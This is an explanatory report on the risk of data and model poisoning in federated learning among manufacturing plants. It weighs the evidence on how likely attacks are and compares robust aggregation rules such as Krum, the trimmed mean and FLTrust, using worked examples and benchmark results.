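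Accuracy reveals less of the damage to a class when that class makes up a smaller share of the test data. In a test with 28 equally common textures, a model could misclassify every image of one texture and lose only 3.6 points of accuracy. With three equally common printing states, the same failure would lower accuracy by 33 points. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that their attack lowers accuracy less when the task has more classes.

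F1 scores vary with the method of averaging. Suppose 95% of traffic is normal, seven kinds of attack make up the rest, and a model labels everything normal. It detects no attacks, but its weighted F1 score is 0.93, while its macro F1 score is 0.12. Comparing F1 scores from two papers is risky unless both average them the same way. Plant operators should also ask for recall on each type of defect or attack.

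None of the experiments in the table used records of machine failures. Poisoned labels could do more harm in such records because failures are rare. A plant with 12 failures a year would lose half of its failure examples if someone marked six of them as normal operation. The DNP3 test gives little guidance on this, since its 7,326 records are enough for 666 examples of each class.

### Simulated plants and chosen attacks

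Most of the "participants" in these experiments are parts of one dataset. The five Missouri factories have the same printer, sensors and alloy, and differ only in how many records of each state they hold. Even the physical computers in Huang and colleagues' test received parts of a single dataset.

Such splits leave out many of the differences between real plants, which makes defence easier. Even so, the Missouri detector excluded an honest factory. In a real consortium, that factory's faults would no longer influence the shared model, and the factory might well leave. Alkazaz found a similar problem with Krum, which scored 0.64 on the most uneven data without any attack, while federated averaging scored 0.743.

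The researchers also chose both the attacks and the defences, and the results for Krum show how much these choices can matter. Liu and colleagues, presenting a new attack, found that it still succeeded 75% of the time against Krum. Alkazaz, presenting a new defence called FedSecure, found that Krum raised the F1 score under label flipping from 0.412 to 0.718, but that FedSecure did better. Anley and colleagues found that Krum improved on federated averaging by only about two to four points on CIC-IDS2018. All three results can be correct, because the attacks and data were different, but none shows how Krum would perform against an attacker who had studied a particular consortium's defence.

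These experiments are better suited to comparing methods under identical conditions than to predicting real damage. Alkazaz's test is useful evidence that a backdoor can survive in a model whose overall score is still tolerable. Liu and colleagues' test usefully suggests that a defence that stops older attacks may fail against a newer one. But neither the fall to 35% in Missouri nor the slight loss in the DNP3 test is a reliable estimate of what one bad supplier would do to a working inspection model.

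A consortium can get a more relevant estimate by running a trial on a copy of its own system, with each plant's real records kept separate. The trial should start with all plants honest, both with and without the defence, to show how much the defence itself reduces performance. The organisers can then mislabel one plant's data at a time, beginning with the largest plant, and measure recall for each type of defect. They should repeat every run with several random seeds and include the plant with the most unusual honest data. It would also help if the people who design the poisoned data had no part in choosing the defence.

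## Judging how serious the risk is in practice

Experiments are only a rough guide to the danger in working systems, and some researchers think they exaggerate it. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that earlier studies gave the attacker far more participants than anyone could control. Those studies often assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, which for Google's phone keyboard would mean about 250 million phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they had inside access to such systems but were also judging their employer's technology.

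### Why the sceptics expect little harm

Sceptics point to the cost of an attack. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, rent a network of hacked phones, or build one. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the app changed. Anyone with that much control could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud or ransomware. Drawing on surveys and discussions among specialists, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit on compromised participants at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

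They tested untargeted attacks at these levels on three public datasets, because the data in real federated systems is proprietary. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost with plain averaging and no defence.

| Task | Participants | Picked per round | Loss from data poisoning at 0.1% | Loss from model poisoning at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 50 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
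| Small photographs | 1,000 | 25 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 0.1 | 9.0 |

With robust aggregation, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious. In one test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of participants sending altered updates, two of the three robust rules lost no accuracy and the third lost less than 5%.

The paper reports the handwriting test inconsistently. Its introduction gives the losses in the table, but its results section gives about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, which reverses which attack caused the larger loss. The model poisoning figures for the other two tasks are also hard to interpret. A share of 0.01% would be a tenth of a participant in the photograph test and half a participant in the shopping test, so the researchers must have set the attack rate in some other way,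 perhaps as a probability.

Shejwalkar and colleagues probably understate the damage from model poisoning, because they compared the best accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack. In their handwriting test, three or four participants were malicious. The server would first pick one after about 200 rounds on average, and would do so within 500 rounds in about nine runs in ten. They found that, with plain averaging, model poisoning stops all further learning as soon as the server picks a malicious participant. The reported loss may therefore reflect the model's accuracy before that round rather than at the end of training. To limit its loss to the reported figure, an operator would have to store every version of the model, test each one reliably and return to the best.

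A later test comes closer to a consortium of plants, with 50 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all taking part in every round. Each organisation collected data from the same number of users. The attacker controlled some of these users, and each of them supplied wrongly labelled data in 100 times the normal amount. The malicious users were spread across all the organisations in one version and concentrated in a few in the other. The server used plain averaging. The paper describes the effect as negligible in both versions, but it shows the losses only in a chart, without stating the numbers.

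Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test model poisoning between organisations because they consider it impractical. An attacker would have to break into a large company and stay there for a long time. Members that colluded would risk breaching their contracts, and a member that hacked another would risk prosecution. The researchers also argue that large data breaches are short-lived and let an intruder steal information but not change the company's systems.

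### Backdoors under less favourable conditions

Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on backdoors. They simulated 100 participants, of whom between one and ten were malicious, on tasks using images, text and tables of records. The server picked ten participants at random each round and used federated averaging without any defence. The researchers tested each backdoor under "ideal" conditions, with similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections, and then under "practical" conditions, with uneven data, slower computers and failed uploads.

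Many papers report only how well a backdoor works in the last round. Chen and colleagues used the last tenth of the rounds instead, which is 50 rounds out of 500 or 200 out of 2,000. They calculated three things over this period:

- Sustained success is the average share of inputs with the trigger on which the backdoor works.
- Stability is the standard deviation of that share from round to round, so a low value means a stable backdoor.
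- The cost to normal accuracy is visible in the average accuracy on ordinary inputs and in how much that accuracy varies.

Suppose one backdoor works 60% of the time in every round, while another alternates between 10% and 95% and happens to finish on 95%. The first has the higher sustained success, at 60% with a standard deviation of zero, compared with 52.5% and a standard deviation of 42.5 points for the second. A test of the final round alone would make the second look much stronger.

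Under ideal conditions, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the data. On hospital discharge records, a backdoor that used inputs rarely found in honest data remained effective at every share of malicious participants, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, a backdoor split among several attackers reached a high success rate at one share of malicious participants, but normal accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would probably have noticed. Adding attackers did not always make a backdoor stronger.

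Several backdoors still had high success rates on small photographs and on both text tasks. In a plant, inspection models use images, while maintenance and network models mostly use tables of readings. The results suggest that backdoors might threaten inspection models more consistently than the others, but the study had only two datasets of each type, and on photographs the success rates also varied widely from round to round.

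Chen and colleagues also built untargeted attacks and defined measures for them, but left out the results because they were incomplete. Their study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 2021 results, which cover only untargeted attacks. Neither paper reports how well an attack on a single class would work, such as one that makes an inspection model miss weak solder joints.

### What changes with five plants

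In most of these tests, a bad participant was one of many and was absent from most rounds. The table compares the tests with a consortium of five plants, one of which is bad, assuming that all participants have equal weights.

| Setting | Share of participants that are bad | Weight of a bad one when it takes part | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, handwriting with model poisoning | 0.01% | 2% | About 1 in 200 |
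| Shejwalkar and colleagues, 50 organisations with one poisoned | 2% | 2% | All |
| Chen and colleagues, fewest attackers | 1% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Chen and colleagues, most attackers | 10% | 10% | About 2 in 3 |
| Five plants with one bad | 20% | 20% | All |

One bad plant in a consortium of five is 20% of the participants, far more than 0.01%. Twenty percent is the bottom of the 20% to 50% range that Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using. Their criticism is fair for phone keyboards, but a small consortium reaches that range with a single bad plant. They also found that one model poisoner stops the shared model from learning under plain averaging, and this would apply as soon as the plant began sending altered updates.

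The result with 50 organisations is also less reassuring than it looks, because one poisoned organisation had a fiftieth of the weight, not a fifth. The attackers were also users supplying data to an otherwise honest organisation. In a factory, the closest equivalent would be a few bad machines or careless labellers. The result applies less to a plant that has swapped its label codes, because all of that plant's labels would be wrong.

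The effect also depends on how the server weights the organisations. Suppose 0.1% of all users are malicious and all belong to one organisation. They are only 5% of its users but supply about 84% of its data, because each sends 100 times the normal amount. If the server weights all organisations equally, this one contributes 2% of the average. If the server weights by the amount of data, as federated averaging usually does, its share rises to about 11%, and it would be about half if 1% of all users were malicious. The paper attributes the small effect to the many honest organisations outweighing the few bad ones, which is more plausible with equal weights.

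Some of the weakening that Chen and colleagues found might carry over to plants. They explain it partly by random sampling of participants, which a consortium normally lacks. But the settings they list for their ideal and practical conditions differ only in data, computers and connections, so if the server sampled participants the same way under both, sampling cannot explain the difference. Uneven data might explain it, and plants also have uneven data.

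An unstable backdoor can still do serious harm in a plant, because the plant installs one version of the model and may use it for weeks. With the alternating backdoor in the example above, the plant would have an even chance of installing a version in which the trigger works 95% of the time. A team monitoring every training round might notice the swings, but a plant that received only the finished model would not see them.

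### How well contracts and professional IT protect a plant

Some argue that contracts should deter members from cheating and that professional software maintenance should keep intruders out. Recent figures on break-ins at manufacturers cast doubt on the second claim.

Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks, tracked 119 ransomware groups that targeted industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 in 2024. They hit 3,300 organisations, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers. The intruders stayed in plant networks for an average of 42 days.

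Six weeks is long enough for an intruder to affect a shared model. The intruder would be present for 42 rounds if the plants trained daily and for six if they trained weekly. In the earlier one-parameter example, six rounds of poisoned updates would move the model almost halfway to its new balance, and 42 would move it nearly all the way.

Dragos' *Launched*, which announces the company's annual review, gives some reasons why intruders can stay so long. The company found poor separation between the office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments, and adequate monitoring of the plant network in only 46%. Compromised remote-access credentials played a part in 73% of the incidents it responded to. 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should lead to a security investigation. At a plant without such criteria, a sudden fall in an inspection model's recall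 might never reach the security team.

Dragos sells protection against these problems, and organisations that hire a security company may not be typical. But *Manufacturers make patching progress, but identity management still major weakness* (Geller, 2026) also describes widespread misconfigurations in the sector, including remote-access software reachable from the internet.

The evidence on motives is more favourable to the sceptics. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which 87% of the attackers in manufacturing were outsiders seeking money. Espionage was a motive in about 20% of the breaches, up from 3% a year earlier. Spies have more reason than extortionists to stay hidden, but they usually want to copy data, not change it. *Attacker Targeting Manufacturing and Others* (gHale, 2026) reports a warning from the FBI and other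 agencies about hackers linked to China whose targets included critical manufacturing. The agencies described hackers stealing sensitive data, not altering systems.

Some intruders do prepare to interfere with production. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes several government-aligned groups that identified engineering workstations in 2025 and copied configuration and alarm files, which could help them affect physical processes. An intruder with that much access and patience might also be able to find the computer that trains the plant's model.

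Breach statistics are of little use for estimating how often insiders tamper with data. According to *Verizon Unveils Latest Data Breach Report*, system intrusion, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and basic attacks on web applications account for 91% of manufacturing breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's report. That leaves at most 9% for everything else, including misuse of access by staff. But Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone obtained data without permission, so an employee who quietly changed labels would not appear in these figures.

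Manufacturers cannot assume that professional IT will keep intruders out, but most intruders probably have little interest in a shared inspection model, because encrypting a plant's files and demanding payment brings in money much sooner. The main exception is a shared intrusion-detection model, since an intruder who weakens it can stay hidden for longer. Faults, such as a camera slipping out of position, need no motive, and neither contracts nor firewalls prevent them.

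### What practitioners rely on

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners. None gave manufacturing as their main field, and 12 worked on healthcare or finance. About half had systems in production, and the others were working on prototypes.

All of them said that their projects depended on legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship. The contracts cover how training works, what data each member should supply, who may use the model and what the penalties are for violations. Kuo and colleagues point out that these contracts provide no additional defence against attacks, but give members a legal means of retaliation and enough trust to go ahead.

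To use a penalty clause, a member would need evidence of who sent the bad update, and perhaps of whether they did so deliberately. This evidence could be hard to get. The interviewees said that developers usually have only limited access to another organisation's systems when looking for an error. Where no outside platform supported the network, some interviewees had doubts about results from other sites even when no error had appeared. A contract could make evidence easier to get by requiring members to keep their training data and logs and to let an agreed investigator examine them.

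Every deployment also had a single trusted coordinator, usually the leading member, with a platform company sometimes sharing the role. The coordinator signs up members, combines the updates and monitors the system. One interviewee in finance said outside partners wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to one another. In a network like that, a plant would depend on the coordinator to tell it about a problem at another site.

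The members were usually of similar size, because those with a lot of data were reluctant to help those with little. Many projects required roughly equal contributions for the same reason. This rule was meant to be fair, but it also prevents one member from dominating the average.

Healthcare and finance may also have stricter controls than many factories. An interviewee in finance said existing rules require a company to approve each model update and then monitor the model in use. A small parts supplier may have no comparable controls. The interviews therefore show that organisations can work together using contracts and trust, but they provide no direct evidence that contracts and trust would be enough among competing manufacturers.

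### What a lack of reported attacks can mean

The two sceptical papers rely on simulations and on arguments about what an attacker could afford, not on records of real incidents. Kuo and colleagues list work with untrusted parties among the challenges that practitioners face, but their list contains no case of a member poisoning a model. This silence may mean that attacks are rare. It could also have other causes:

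- There are few systems to attack. One platform developer told Kuo and colleagues that there were not yet many large-scale successes, and the two Siemens plants belong to the same company.
- The operators may not have noticed a small loss of accuracy.
- They may have noticed the damage but blamed it on a fault. Dragos warns that organisations without live monitoring of plant traffic cannot work out what happened during an incident, because the data soon disappears.
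- They may have kept the incident private. Kuo and colleagues found a general lack of openness between industry and researchers, and a supplier would have obvious reasons not to announce that its inspection model had let defects through.

Even a complete record would not prove much yet. Suppose ten consortia have each run for two years without an attack, which gives 20 years of operation in total. If each consortium suffered an average of r attacks per year, the probability of seeing none would be

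probability of no attacks = e^(−20r)

This is 5% when r is 0.15, so the record would still be compatible with about one attack every seven years in each consortium. If only one attack in ten became public, the limit would rise to 1.5 attacks per year, which is too high to be useful.

### Deciding without a known attack rate

A consortium can still work out how often an attack would have to happen for a defence to be worth its cost:

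break-even rate = yearly cost of the defence / loss from one attack that it prevents

In the earlier inspection example, a fall in recall from 95% to 60% caused five plants to miss 175 extra defects a day. If that lasted for 42 days, the average stay that Dragos reports for ransomware intruders, the plants would miss 7,350 extra defects. At €100 each, these would cost €735,000. A defence that cost €30,000 a year would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack about every 24 years. Twenty years without a reported attack could not rule out a rate that low.

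The answer depends heavily on how soon the plants notice the problem. If inspectors found it after three days, the loss would be €52,500, and the defence would have to prevent one attack roughly every 21 months to break even. A plant that already checks a good sample of passed parts therefore has less to gain from expensive protection on the server.

The rate should include accidental faults as well as attacks if the defence would stop both. Nobody in these studies measured how often faults corrupt an industrial model, but drifting sensors and labelling mistakes are ordinary in a factory and probably more common than sabotage. The consortium should also subtract any value it loses because the defence makes the model worse in normal use. For parts whose failure could injure someone, such as brake components, an average cost per missed defect is a poor basis for the decision, because a single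 miss may be unacceptable.

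## Choosing a rule for combining updates

A consortium can apply the same break-even calculation to a new rule for combining updates. Federated averaging lets a single update move the result by any amount. Robust aggregation limits how far a few bad updates can move it, usually by giving less influence to updates that are unusually large or far from the rest. An honest plant with unusual data can also send such updates, so the rule may reduce that plant's influence too.

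### How the main rules work

Norm bounding limits the norm of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. If the norm exceeds a threshold, the server scales the whole update down to the threshold and then averages as usual. A bad participant keeps its normal weight in the average but can no longer make up for a small weight by sending a huge update.

Centred clipping limits how far an update may lie from the previous round's result. If v is that result and xᵢ is participant i's update, the server calculates

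new result = v + (1/n) × Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / distance between xᵢ and v)

Here n is the number of participants and τ is the greatest distance allowed.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the proposed changes to each parameter and picks the middle one. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest changes and averages the rest, where f is the number of bad participants the consortium wants to withstand. With three or four members and f = 1, the two rules give the same result. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules under the assumption that all machines draw their data from the same source, which is rarely true of plants.

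The geometric median of a set of updates is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It has no direct formula, so the server approximates it in repeated steps. Suppose three honest plants each improve a different parameter and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

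Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects a single update:

1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others.
3. The update with the lowest total becomes the combined update.

Multi-Krum instead averages several low-scoring updates, but descriptions differ on how many. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) allows up to n − f − 2, which is two out of five. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a stricter condition, which requires at least seven members to average even two updates.

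Bulyan adds a second filter to Krum. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version in which the server keeps the n − 2f − 2 updates that score best under Krum, then averages the n − 4f − 2 of them closest to their median. With seven members and f = 1, the server keeps three updates and uses only one.

FLTrust compares updates with a trusted reference instead of with each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, include it in a benchmark of 17 defences. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to get a reference update, and gives each participant a trust score:

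trust score = max(0, cosine of the angle between its update and the reference)

The cosine is 1 when an update points in the same direction as the reference, 0 when it is at a right angle to it, and −1 when it points in the opposite direction. The server rescales every update to the length of the reference, then averages the updates, weighting each by its trust score.

If the reference is (1, 0), two plants that send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) score 0.8 and 0.6, while a bad plant that sends (−9, 0) scores 0. The average weighted by these scores is about (0.71, 0). An honest plant would also score 0 if it sent (0, 1) because it had learned about a fault missing from the server's data.

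FedGreed tests models directly on trusted data. The server measures the loss of each participant's model on that data and starts with the model that has the lowest loss. It then adds the next best models to the average, one at a time, as long as the loss keeps falling. The method needs only one honest participant per round, but it also depends on how well the test data covers each plant's products.

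### How many members each rule needs

Most of these rules work only if bad participants are a small enough minority. In the table, d is the number of parameters.

| Rule | Fewest members for one bad participant | For two | Work on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding, centred clipping | No fixed number, but each bad participant adds to the error | Same | n × d |
| Median, trimmed mean | 3 | 5 | About n × d, plus sorting |
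| Geometric median | 3 | 5 | n × d for each repeated step |
| Krum | 5 | 7 | n² × d |
| Bulyan | 7 | 11 | n² × d |
| FLTrust | No majority needed | Same | n × d, plus training on the server |

To tolerate one bad plant, a consortium therefore needs at least five members to use Krum and at least seven to use Bulyan. For the median, trimmed mean and geometric median, Zhang and colleagues' own table requires four members instead of three. With two members, no rule that only compares updates can help, because the server cannot tell which of two conflicting updates is bad.

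The limits are set by the number of participants, not companies. If a supplier registers three production lines separately and an intruder takes over its network, f is three instead of one. If each company sends one combined update, f stays at one.

Computing time matters less. Krum's computing time grows with the square of the number of participants, but five plants have only ten pairs to compare. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and both kinds of median took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. That is still a small burden for a server that handles a few updates per round.

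### The same rules with similar and varied plants

The next table applies the rules to one parameter and five plants. In the first three columns, four plants are honest and their updates average 1.0. The similar plants propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the varied plants propose 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8. In the last column, all five plants are honest and propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0.

| Rule | Similar plants, bad update −9 | Varied plants, bad update −9 | Varied plants, bad plant copies 0.2 | Five honest plants, one at 3.0 |
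|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest plants | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Plain averaging | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Norm bounding, threshold 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Centred clipping, v = 1 and τ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.967 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 1.033 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.6 or 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

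With a single parameter, the geometric median is the same as the median.

Trimming one value at each end removes the −9, but it also removes the highest honest value. This leaves the similar plants with 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.967 however low the bad value goes. For the varied plants, the same rule gives 0.733. Their error is eight times as large, 0.267 compared with 0.033, although the honest average and the bad update are the same in both cases.

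In the third column, the bad plant copies an honest plant's update, so there is no good basis for a filter to reject it. Krum selects the copied update because two identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours. Plain averaging does better here than the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. Centred clipping does best, but only because it started from a correct previous result.

### The error that no rule can remove

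Heterogeneity among honest plants limits how accurate any combining rule can be. Suppose a server receives updates of 1.0 from four plants and 3.0 from a fifth, and one of the five may be bad. If the fifth is bad, the honest average is 1.0. If one of the first four is bad and is copying the other three, the honest average is 1.5. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so its safest choice is 1.25, which is wrong by 0.25 either way.

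*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that, whatever algorithm the server uses, the worst-case error is at least proportional to the share of bad participants multiplied by the variance between honest participants' gradients. More rounds of training don't reduce this lower bound.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a sharper version. Their theorem has these conditions:

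- Of n participants, f are bad, with f greater than 0 and less than n/2.
- The honest participants' average loss is smooth and bowl-shaped. Its curvature is at least μ and at most L, where μ is greater than 0 and less than L.
- For every possible model, the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean is at most G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)², with G greater than 0.

An algorithm is resilient with error ε if it always finds a model whose average loss for the honest participants is within ε of the lowest possible, whichever f participants are bad. According to the theorem, this is possible only if

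f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and

ε ≥ (1 / 8μ) × (f / (n − (2 + B²) × f)) × G²

G measures how much the honest plants still disagree when the model is at its best for the group. B measures how fast their disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point.

With one bad plant in five and B = 0, the minimum error is G²/(24μ). Suppose the numbers in the example with four plants at 1.0 and one at 3.0 are each plant's best value for the parameter, and the loss is the squared loss ½(w − c)² from the earlier example. Then μ = 1 and the largest possible G² is 0.75. The minimum error is therefore about 0.031, which is the loss when the parameter is off by 0.25.

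Under the same assumptions, the theoretical minimum loss is about 0.0002 for the four similar plants and 0.017 for the varied ones. If the bad plant always sends the lowest value, the trimmed mean's loss is 0.0006 for the similar plants and 0.036 for the varied ones. These losses are within about three times the minimum, so a better rule could recover only part of them.

B determines how many bad plants a consortium can withstand at all. Suppose only one of four honest plants has data that affects a certain parameter, perhaps because a particular fault occurs only there. B² is then 3, and the share of bad participants has to stay below 1/5, so one bad plant in five is too many. The server receives two updates that move the parameter in different directions and three that don't change it, and it has no way to determine which of those two came from the honest plant.

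In Allouah and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, each participant had images of only one digit. The trimmed mean, Krum and both kinds of median all failed once more than a quarter of participants were bad, well below the classical limit of one half.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the minimum error can be avoided if a model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data perfectly. The honest gradients are then all zero at the best model, so G is zero, and training can reach that model as long as bad participants are few enough. A large neural network might fit the data from several plants this well, but not if two plants label the same kind of borderline part differently.

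*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with four of the same authors, compared how close the rules come to the limit. It rated each rule by κ, which also appeared in the fine-tuning formula. A rule's squared error is at most κ times the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean. The paper's formulas give the following values of κ, leaving out constant factors.

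| Rule | κ with one bad in 5 | κ with one bad in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Krum | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Median, geometric median | 1.78 | 1.11 |

Adding honest members greatly improves the guarantee for the trimmed mean but hardly changes it for the other rules. These are worst-case guarantees, and a rule can do much better against a particular attack.

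### What an unusual honest plant loses

In the last column of the five-plant table, none of the plants is an attacker. The plant that sent 3.0 might be the only one that makes a certain board, yet the median is 1.0, and would still be 1.0 if that plant had sent 30. Norm bounding and centred clipping reduce the plant's influence but do not remove it.

If this happens in every round, the shared model may never learn what appears only in that plant's data. Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect with 20 honest participants and no attackers. They gave participants different handwritten digits and made each successive digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4%. The researchers say that models trained with rules scoring below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits. In a factory, the rare classes would probably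 be the defects.

Another test used the copying attack, with five bad participants out of 25 and all digits equally common. Accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. When participants had similar data, the same attack did little harm.

A plant in this position pays for a model that serves the others. The consortium should therefore test the model with and without the rule and measure recall at each plant, because an average could hide a drop at one of them.

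### Mixing updates before combining them

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less than individual plants' updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard any of them. But one bad participant corrupts its whole group's average, so with groups of two, the share of bad inputs to the rule can double.

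The table shows accuracy with and without groups of two.

| Rule | No attacker | With bucketing | Copying attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Bucketing helped most where every participant was unusual in its own way, but it would not help the plant at 3.0. Five plants form two pairs and a single, and the group containing the 3.0 always has the highest average. The median of the three group averages is therefore at most 1.1.

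*Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing because its protection depends on a random shuffle. It proposes nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. For the varied plants and a bad update of −9, all four honest updates become 1.0 and the trimmed mean is exactly 1.0. A less extreme bad value can still do harm. If the bad plant sends −0.2, mixing followed by trimming gives 0.667, slightly worse than the 0.733 from trimming alone. Mixing does give a better worst-case guarantee, especially for Krum and the two medians, whose κ it reduces to roughly the best possible value.

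Momentum deals with a different source of variation. Each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest gradient

With β = 0.9, momentum averages roughly the last ten gradients. This smooths out the noise from training on small random batches, which makes a small but persistent bias harder to hide. It does not reduce lasting differences between plants. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against the strongest attacks when the data was uneven, but that adding bucketing improved almost every rule.

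They recommend centred clipping for practical use. Its weakness is that the distance τ should depend on how much honest updates vary. They set τ with a fixed formula and left automatic tuning to future work.

### How the rules compare in benchmarks

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules without an attack by training a model on small photographs spread unevenly over 1,000 participants. Plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the geometric median 84.6%, the median 84.2% and Bulyan 81.1%. Krum reached 46.9%, because it learns from a single participant in each round. From tests with few attackers, they concluded that norm bounding protected the model as well as more complicated rules did.

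Zhang and colleagues tested a much larger share of attackers, running 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits and small photographs. Their settings suggest that four of the 20 participants in the photograph tests were malicious, the equivalent of one plant in five. Every participant joined every round, as in a consortium. The table gives their results for photographs with uneven data. Accuracy is the average under model poisoning attacks. The last column is the average success rate of label flipping and backdoor attacks, so lower is better.

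| Rule | Accuracy, one local step per round | Accuracy, several local steps | Success of targeted attacks, several local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.1% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Norm bounding | 63.5% | 67.6% | 58.3% |
| Centred clipping | 54.3% | 64.1% | 53.9% |
| Median | 61.0% | 71.0% | 59.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 56.1% | 64.3% | 61.7% |
| Geometric median | 63.4% | 69.6% | 57.6% |
| Krum | 43.9% | 57.5% | 10.5% |
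| Multi-Krum | 46.0% | 71.5% | 8.2% |
| Bulyan | 43.3% | 71.4% | 13.4% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 24.2% | 44.7% | 55.6% |
| FLTrust | 69.3% | 70.8% | 45.1% |

Plants normally take several local steps before each upload, so the last two columns are closer to practice. The median and Multi-Krum protected overall accuracy about equally well, but only Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan stopped most targeted attacks. The median did no better than plain averaging against targeted attacks. A consortium worried about backdoors would therefore choose differently from one worried about faulty sensors. Even Multi-Krum's low figure is an average over known attacks, and Liu and colleagues' newer attack on defect images usually got past Krum.

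Some of the weaker results may be due to the settings. With four bad participants, trimming fewer than four values at each end would leave some bad values in. Putting 20 participants into groups of two would give Krum ten inputs, of which four could be bad, but Krum needs at least eleven inputs to withstand four bad ones. Centred clipping scored modestly although Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it, perhaps because the right τ differs between tasks.

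The tests on digits appear to have had 24 malicious participants out of 50, more than either Krum or Bulyan is designed to tolerate. Averaged over all settings, these two rules reached 58.4% and 56.4% under model poisoning, below plain averaging at 62.4%. FLTrust reached 92.0%, but its server had clean data from the same source as the participants' data, so a consortium whose trusted images come from one plant should expect a lower result.

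Newer methods also rely on some form of trust. Kritharakis and colleagues tested FedGreed with up to 80% of participants malicious, and report that it beat averaging, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Multi-Krum in most cases. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows at least two honest participants. The server groups the updates by similarity, uses the known participants to identify the honest group, then tries to recover honest outliers that the first grouping left out. The paper reports better results than earlier methods at both low and high shares of attackers. The method could suit a manufacturer that trusts two of its own plants but not its suppliers, though it assumes at least four honest participants in total.

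Raj and colleagues warn that researchers use different datasets, data splits and attacks, which makes defences hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing everything in one framework, but they use public images rather than factory data.

### What the software offers

Few federated learning platforms include any of these rules. Of the 14 that Chen and colleagues surveyed in 2026, only three list one:

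- IBM FL lists Krum.
- Flower lists Krum and Bulyan.
- FedScope, from Alibaba, lists Krum, Bulyan and others.

The platforms without a defence against poisoned updates include FATE from WeBank, PySyft from OpenMined, PaddleFL from Baidu, FedML, and Google's simulator TFF. Chen and colleagues say these platforms lack defences because the methods are complex and need more computing power and extra infrastructure. The survey does not cover Katulu's platform, which the Siemens plants use.

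A consortium of three or four plants could use neither Krum nor Bulyan, so even a platform that lists a defence might not offer a suitable one. The consortium's engineers may have to add a rule themselves. The median and trimmed mean are easy to implement, and Kritharakis and colleagues ran both on Flower, along with FedGreed.

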